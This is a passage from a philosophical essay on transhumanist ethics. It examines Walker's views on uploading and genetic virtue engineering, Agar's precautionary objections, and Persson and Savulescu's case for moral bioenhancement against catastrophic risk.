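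Walker's own article, *Personal Identity and Uploading* (2011), appeared in the same journal issue. He cites Agar's argument but does not answer the wager, because he assumes "without argument" that computers can be conscious. He asks only whether a conscious copy would be you, and he answers by distinguishing a type from its tokens. Shakespeare's manuscript of *Hamlet* is lost, but anyone can still read the play, because the play is a type and each copy is a token of it. Walker thinks uploading likewise destroys the token person and preserves the type.

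Walker supports this with a thought experiment in which you will have a stroke tonight that will ruin your memory and intelligence, and aliens offer to replace you with a healthy replica. Most people he asked preferred that the replica survive. Walker infers that it can be rational to give up the token for a large enough benefit, such as immortality or enhancement. The transhumanist philosopher Patrick Hopkins, whose argument The New Atlantis reported, denied that uploading preserves identity at all. Walker replied that exact similarity may be all the identity we want in cases like the stroke.

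If Walker is right, the wager is no longer a choice between plain survival and death, because uploading loses something even if Kurzweil is right about computers. This makes uploading slightly less attractive than Agar's own table of outcomes suggests. The chance that the copy is not conscious is unchanged. The wager does not apply to engineered children, who never had a biological mind to copy, so it does not affect Walker's argument about extinction.

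### Which course is safe

Agar lets a dying patient gamble on uploading. Walker's argument about extinction amounts to the claim that humanity is in that patient's position.

Agar's precautionary argument depends on remaining human being the safe default, which Walker denies. Agar says that when an action has unknown and possibly bad results, we should assume the worst and prepare for it before going ahead. Radical enhancers must therefore show that their hopeful scenarios are "not only possible but also very probable", and because they have not, he concludes that they should stop. But remaining human also has unknown and possibly bad results, including extinction. If we assume the worst about both courses, the principle forbids both.

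Agar could say that creating posthumans may be irreversible, whereas people who stay human can change their minds later. This advantage of staying human justifies asking more of the enhancers. But it shrinks as *h*, the risk of extinction in a human-only future, goes up, because extinction is irreversible too.

The human ways of life Agar values might matter more than any reduction in this risk of extinction. If posthumans were certain to replace us, those ways of life would end whether or not the plan worked. Even then, Agar has some reason to prefer posthumans to nothing, because he concedes that the values behind our desire for longer lives and greater abilities would "doubtless survive our radical enhancement". His position is harder to maintain if humans and posthumans could live side by side. Human ways of life require living humans, so a high enough risk of extinction should worry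 Agar as much as anyone.

The earlier inequality can show how likely success must be. Suppose that good posthumans carry a 0.1 risk of extinction and otherwise leave humans free to live as they do now, and that bad posthumans, as Agar fears, would destroy everything he values even if they let some humans live. The chance that human ways of life continue is then 0.9 × *p*, where *p* is the chance that posthumans turn out wise and good. Without posthumans it is 1 − *h*, where *h* is the risk of extinction if they are never created. For Agar to favour creating them, *p* must exceed 0.56 if *h* is 0.5, and 0.83 if *h* is 0.25. So on his own values an extinction risk could outweigh the case for staying human, but success would have to be much more likely than Walker's survival argument alone requires. When *h* is 0.25, Agar's demand that success be "very probable" is about right.

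Agar can argue for the lower figure by appealing to moderate enhancement. Walker compares creating posthumans with relinquishment and with a policy that leaves human nature unaltered. Agar would alter it, but only up to roughly the level of the best humans now alive. If stupidity and viciousness are what make technology dangerous, a population with more Einsteins and fewer would-be murderers should be safer than ours, and nobody would have to create a new kind of being.

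## Whether virtue can be engineered: the Genetic Virtue Program and Persson and Savulescu

Agar doubts that anyone knows how to improve a being's morals. Walker had sketched a method in a 2003 draft essay, *Genetic Virtue*, seven years before *Humanity's End*. His Genetic Virtue Program (GVP) would find genetic correlates of virtues such as truthfulness, justice and caring, and enhance them. He published a fuller version, *Enhancing genetic virtue*, in 2009. In March 2010 the journal Politics and the Life Sciences published six commentaries on it and a rejoinder by Walker.

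The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu began arguing in 2008 that humanity needs biological moral improvement to survive. Their case is better known than Walker's and has some of the same problems.

### From virtues to genes

Walker's draft opens with a brawl among about ninety teenagers in an affluent part of Canada that killed one of them. He reasons that if this happens in one of the best places on earth to grow up, upbringing can't be the whole problem. He adds that every known society has had such evils, and infers that some evil comes from human nature. He thinks better upbringing might reduce this evil, but only a change in our biology could end it.

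Philosophers would first describe how a truthful, just or caring person behaves. Psychologists would measure who behaves that way and study twins and adopted children to estimate how much of the variation is genetic. Geneticists would then look for the genes involved. Parents could choose embryos that carry more of the promising variants, or laboratories could engineer embryos to carry them. Walker hopes that children with these variants would learn virtue more easily, but he does not expect genes alone to make them virtuous. A child with genes for caring who grew up in a Nazi youth camp would probably not become caring.

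The program assumes that people have lasting character traits, which some psychologists doubt. In Stanley Milgram's experiment, 40 people believed they were giving a man increasingly strong electric shocks. All of them went up to 300 volts, and 26 went to the maximum of 450. "Situationists" conclude that circumstances explain behaviour better than character does. Walker answers that the subjects may have shared a trait, such as obedience to authority.

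Walker admits that his evidence for the heritability of virtue is circumstantial. Genetic differences typically explain 30 to 50 per cent of the differences in personality. For caring, he cites studies of agreeableness, a broad trait that includes being helpful and compassionate. For truthfulness, he relies on antisocial personality disorder, which is partly heritable and whose criteria include lying. For justice, he cites monkeys that punish disloyal allies and Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that children everywhere pass through the same stages of moral reasoning.

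The last example shows a confusion in the proposal. Heritability measures how far genes explain *differences* among people. If all children developed a sense of justice in the same way, there would be no differences to explain, and its heritability would be zero however much it depended on genes. The same is true of any obedience that everyone shares. Comparing good people with bad ones cannot reveal a flaw that both groups have, so Walker's method can do less about an evil the more that evil is part of human nature itself.

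The method also falls short of what his argument about extinction requires. Walker would use the genomes of people "we know to be virtuous as prototypes". Copying the best people alive is moderate enhancement in Agar's sense, while "Ship of Fools" calls for beings more virtuous than humans. Engineers might go further by combining more of the favourable variants than anyone has carried, but then they would have no living example to predict the result from.

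### What genetics could deliver

Larry Arnhart, who also wrote for the forum, complained on his blog Darwinian Conservatism that Walker never showed genetic correlates of virtue that are "clear, strong, and manipulable" (*Can Virtue be Genetically Engineered?*, 2010). He found only two candidates in Walker's 2009 article. One was a dopamine receptor gene that two 1996 studies had linked to novelty seeking, but a 2002 meta-analysis found that the link was small. The other was antisocial personality disorder, for which Walker's sources identified no specific genes.

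The biologist Athena Andreadis was harsher. In her forum article, *The tempting illusion of genetic virtue*, she accuses Walker of listing caveats while implying that they hardly matter. In a popular version, *Miranda Wrongs* (2010), she denies that there are genes for virtue or any other complex behavioural trait. She compares single genes to a car's screws and belts, which can stop the car if they are lost but do not make it run.

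Her criticism of changing complex traits through single genes doesn't apply to Walker, who wrote in 2003 that virtues probably involve many interacting genes. Two of her other points do apply. Genes interact and have several effects, so altering them for one purpose can do harm elsewhere. The known effects were also tiny, with the six genomic regions then thought to contribute most to IQ accounting for about 1 per cent of it.

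A formula from quantitative genetics shows how much this matters. Suppose parents pick the highest-scoring of ten embryos, using a genetic score that explains a fraction *R*² of the differences among people in some trait. The expected gain, in standard deviations, is about

1.54 × √(*R*²/2).

The 1.54 is the expected value of the best of ten random draws, and the division by two reflects that siblings' scores have half the variance of the population's. If *R*² is 0.01, the gain is 0.11, which would move an average child from the 50th percentile to the 54th. Better research can raise *R*², but not above the trait's heritability. If heritability is 40 per cent, the middle of Walker's range, the gain is at most 0.69, which would take the child to the 75th percentile. So even with perfect knowledge of the genes, one round of selection would produce a somewhat nicer child, not a posthuman. Producing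 a posthuman would take either many generations of selection or the engineering that Andreadis thinks is dangerous.

Anyone who scores a trait also assumes that more of it is better. Arnhart cites Aristotle's view that courage lies between being too fearful and too fearless, and Walker himself borrows Aristotle's account of truthfulness as a mean between boasting and self-deprecation. Posthumans could reach such a mean more reliably than we do, but going past it would not be an improvement.

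### Upbringing, freedom and the aim of ending evil

Walker's main ethical defence of the GVP is that any moral objection to it applies equally to raising children to be good, which nobody proposes to give up. One possible objection is that engineered virtue would deserve less praise because it came more easily. In reply, Walker imagines identical twins, Jill and Lil, who grow up equally virtuous, although only Lil's family and society taught her virtue. He accepts that Jill may deserve more praise, but thinks it would be absurd to stop teaching children virtue for that reason.

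Walker answers the worry about freedom in a similar way. If Abdul is virtuous, his genes evidently did not stop him from choosing freely, so the same genes would not stop his clone. Walker adds that genes influence character but do not determine it. In his forum piece, *Genetically engineered people*, Blackford endorses the parity claim and defends it against the charge that engineering virtue would take away autonomy.

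The parity argument seems right about freedom but is less convincing about mistakes, since a bad theory of upbringing does not alter a child's body. Walker has a strange answer for parents who later change their minds about virtue. According to Arnhart, he suggests that they could send their truthful, caring children to "remedial camps" to make them untruthful and uncaring. Arnhart thought this made Walker sound like a moral relativist, though he doubted that Walker really was one. The suggestion also weakens the survival argument, because if a camp can undo genetic virtue, a violent cult can too. Weaker genetic influence on character would strengthen Walker's reply about freedom but reduce the protection his program offers.

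In *Objecting to the Genetic Virtue Program*, Bronstein argued that history does not make further moral improvement through socialization look as unlikely as Walker supposes, and she cited the Harlem Children's Zone, a social experiment in New York. She also cited the Russian fox-farm experiment, in which breeding for tameness also produced floppy ears and patchy coats. That result helps both sides, because selection changed the foxes' behaviour but changed other traits too.

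In his rejoinder, *In defense of the Genetic Virtue Program*, Walker replied that he had never claimed there was "no prospect" of further improvement through socialization, and had elsewhere recommended more of it. This is true, but Bronstein had accused him only of calling such progress improbable. They actually disagree about how much evil would remain even with good upbringing.

Walker also complained that his critics said little about his overall aim of reducing evil, but some did address it. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate by Specker, Focquaert and colleagues (2014), reports that Robert Sprinkle thought evil might be impossible to eliminate and had never hoped otherwise. Agar objected that we already know poverty, climate change and terrorism are bad, and that fixing them takes more effort and perhaps more non-moral ability, not better moral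 vision. Walker has a fair answer to Agar, since a more caring person might well make more effort.

### Persson and Savulescu's argument

Persson and Savulescu start from a mismatch between human moral psychology and modern life. Our moral psychology evolved in small groups whose simple tools affected only their immediate surroundings and the near future, but we now live in huge societies whose technology can affect the whole planet for centuries. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), they predict that "perhaps millions" of people will acquire the power to destroy life on Earth this century.

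Persson and Savulescu add that harming is easier than benefiting. Most drivers could kill several people today by steering into a crowd, but few will ever have a chance to save as many at once. The bioethicist John Harris offered vaccines as a counterexample. Persson and Savulescu answer that eradicating smallpox took a ten-year campaign covering every country, whereas someone could start an epidemic by releasing the virus in major airports. A life is like a house of cards, which stands only if nearly all the cards stay in place and falls if one goes. The most extreme harm, which they call Ultimate Harm, would make worthwhile life on this planet impossible forever. Nobody can confer an equally large benefit, because that would require guaranteeing that life will continue.

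Some of this concerns how much credit a rescuer deserves, which has little bearing on the risk. Attackers can choose when and how to strike, so defenders must guard against everything. This practical problem counts against Walker too, because his posthumans would be the defenders.

In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), Persson and Savulescu also argue that liberal democracies handle weapons of mass destruction and climate change badly, partly because voters care most about people close to them and about the near future. They think moral education works too slowly to correct this on its own, so they want research into moral bioenhancement as well. Moral bioenhancement means improving moral dispositions by drugs, genetic intervention or other biological means.

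### How the two programs differ

| | Walker | Persson and Savulescu |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Evil of every kind; in "Ship of Fools", extinction | Ultimate Harm, and climate change |
| Traits | Truthfulness, justice, caring | Altruism and a sense of justice |
| Means | Choosing or engineering embryos | Drugs, surgery or genetic changes |
| Who changes | Future children | Humanity at large, including adults |
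| Compulsion | Parents seem to decide | Compulsory, in their 2008 paper |
| Staying human | Posthumans are the goal | Unimportant either way |

The difference in means affects timing. A drug that made people more altruistic could work on adults who already have dangerous knowledge, while the embryos in Walker's program would first have to grow up. But no such drug exists, so the advantage is hypothetical.

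Like Walker, Persson and Savulescu don't think we must stay human. In *Moral Transhumanism* (2010), they argue that medicine should make us more humane even if we cease to be biologically human, because belonging to *Homo sapiens* gives nobody moral value. That conflicts with Agar's species-relativism and would let them accept Walker's posthumans. But their plan could succeed with everyone still human, so it avoids the objection that it saves civilization by replacing us.

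They differ more sharply on compulsion. If parents decide, some will refuse, and Andreadis expects extreme inequality between the enhanced and the rest. She expects massive coercion and a moral monoculture if the state decides. A government would also need a reason to go first. An anonymous commenter on Arnhart's post observed that the last nation to become nonviolent would be tempted to keep its advantage. Walker uses the same disarmament impasse to argue against relinquishment, and it applies to any attempt to make whole populations gentler.

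The two sides have hardly discussed each other. Walker's 2009 article cites Persson and Savulescu's 2008 paper. Cambridge University Press's *Crossref Citations* page for his article lists twenty citing works up to 2015, none by Persson or Savulescu. Such lists miss many citations in books, so this is only weak evidence that they ignored him.

### Whether intelligence should come first

Persson and Savulescu warned in 2008 that cognitive enhancement would speed up science and so give the malicious minority better weapons sooner. The bioethicist Elizabeth Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, replied that moral bioenhancement also requires great scientific progress, and perhaps smarter scientists to achieve it. It is hard to call for faster research on moral bioenhancement while regretting the scientific progress it depends on.

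She also thought they had undervalued science when they compared its advance to a lottery with a 1 per cent chance of losing everything and a 2 per cent chance of a small gain. She argued that this comparison might suit people whose lives are already comfortable, but not those who face disease or crop failure. She added that without cleverer scientists, humanity might fail to stop climate change, which also threatens its survival.

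In their 2011 article, Persson and Savulescu reply to Harris, whose complaint was similar to Fenton's, and much of the reply applies to hers too. They deny wanting to put cognitive enhancement on hold, and ask, "Why can't we have both?" Some of the research that cognitive enhancement speeds up could go towards moral improvement. This removes the inconsistency, but the danger remains because the tools for doing harm may arrive well before the moral remedy.

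Walker had reached much the same position in 2003. He ranked three options: no biological enhancement, enhanced intelligence alone, and enhanced intelligence together with the GVP. Even someone who thinks no enhancement is best, he argued, should prefer enhancing both intelligence and virtue to enhancing intelligence alone if a ban can't be enforced. So Persson and Savulescu's warning is no objection to Walker, who wants both improvements in the same beings. But it would be an objection if intelligence proved much easier to engineer than virtue.

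### The freedom to do wrong

In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, Harris (2010) argued that the only reliable ways to make people better are upbringing, education and general cognitive enhancement. He also feared that moral bioenhancement would take away the freedom to do wrong, which he thought virtue requires. He doubted that it could be targeted precisely, since a treatment for racism might also weaken family ties.

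Persson and Savulescu answer the point about freedom with a dilemma. If freedom is compatible with our choices being fully determined, then enhancement only makes us more often determined to do what we think good, as the most virtuous people already are. If free choices are not fully determined, then enhancement can't fully control them, and we remain free.

This answer works for changes in motive, but Persson and Savulescu also imagined a God Machine, a supercomputer that would predict people's decisions and block any decision to commit an atrocity. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), they argue that it would leave people extensive freedom and that protecting victims justifies the freedom lost. Harris replied in *Moral Blindness* (2016), asking whether something that denies people the chance to choose to be good can count as moral enhancement. His doubt about the label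 is reasonable because, as *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* notes, a person whose actions are restricted may keep all his immoral motives. The machine would act like a very effective police force, and one can favour or oppose it without deciding what virtue is.

### One malicious person

Both programs have to deal with a single person who can cause a catastrophe. Persson and Savulescu accept that a huge population will contain such people unless humanity is "extensively morally enhanced". Whether raising average virtue would help depends on who the attackers are.

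A small rise in average virtue can greatly reduce the number of people at the lowest extreme. Suppose a million people have the means to carry out an attack and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so. The probability of at least one attack is about 63 per cent. Suppose also that virtue follows a bell curve and the attackers are the least virtuous millionth. Raising everyone by 0.69 standard deviations, the most that one round of choosing among ten embryos could achieve in the earlier example, would cut the probability to about 3 per cent.

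If only half the population were enhanced, though, the probability would still be about 40 per cent. This is a problem for Walker's reliance on parents, especially if the families most likely to produce an attacker are least likely to take part. Compulsion would help only if every country imposed it.

The bell curve may also be the wrong model. Some attackers are devoted to a cause, truthful with their friends and willing to die for them, so making them more caring and honest might leave them just as dangerous. And if Persson and Savulescu are right that undetermined choices would limit what enhancement can do, some enhanced people could still choose to attack. Both programs would then still need controls on dangerous materials and people to watch for the exceptions.
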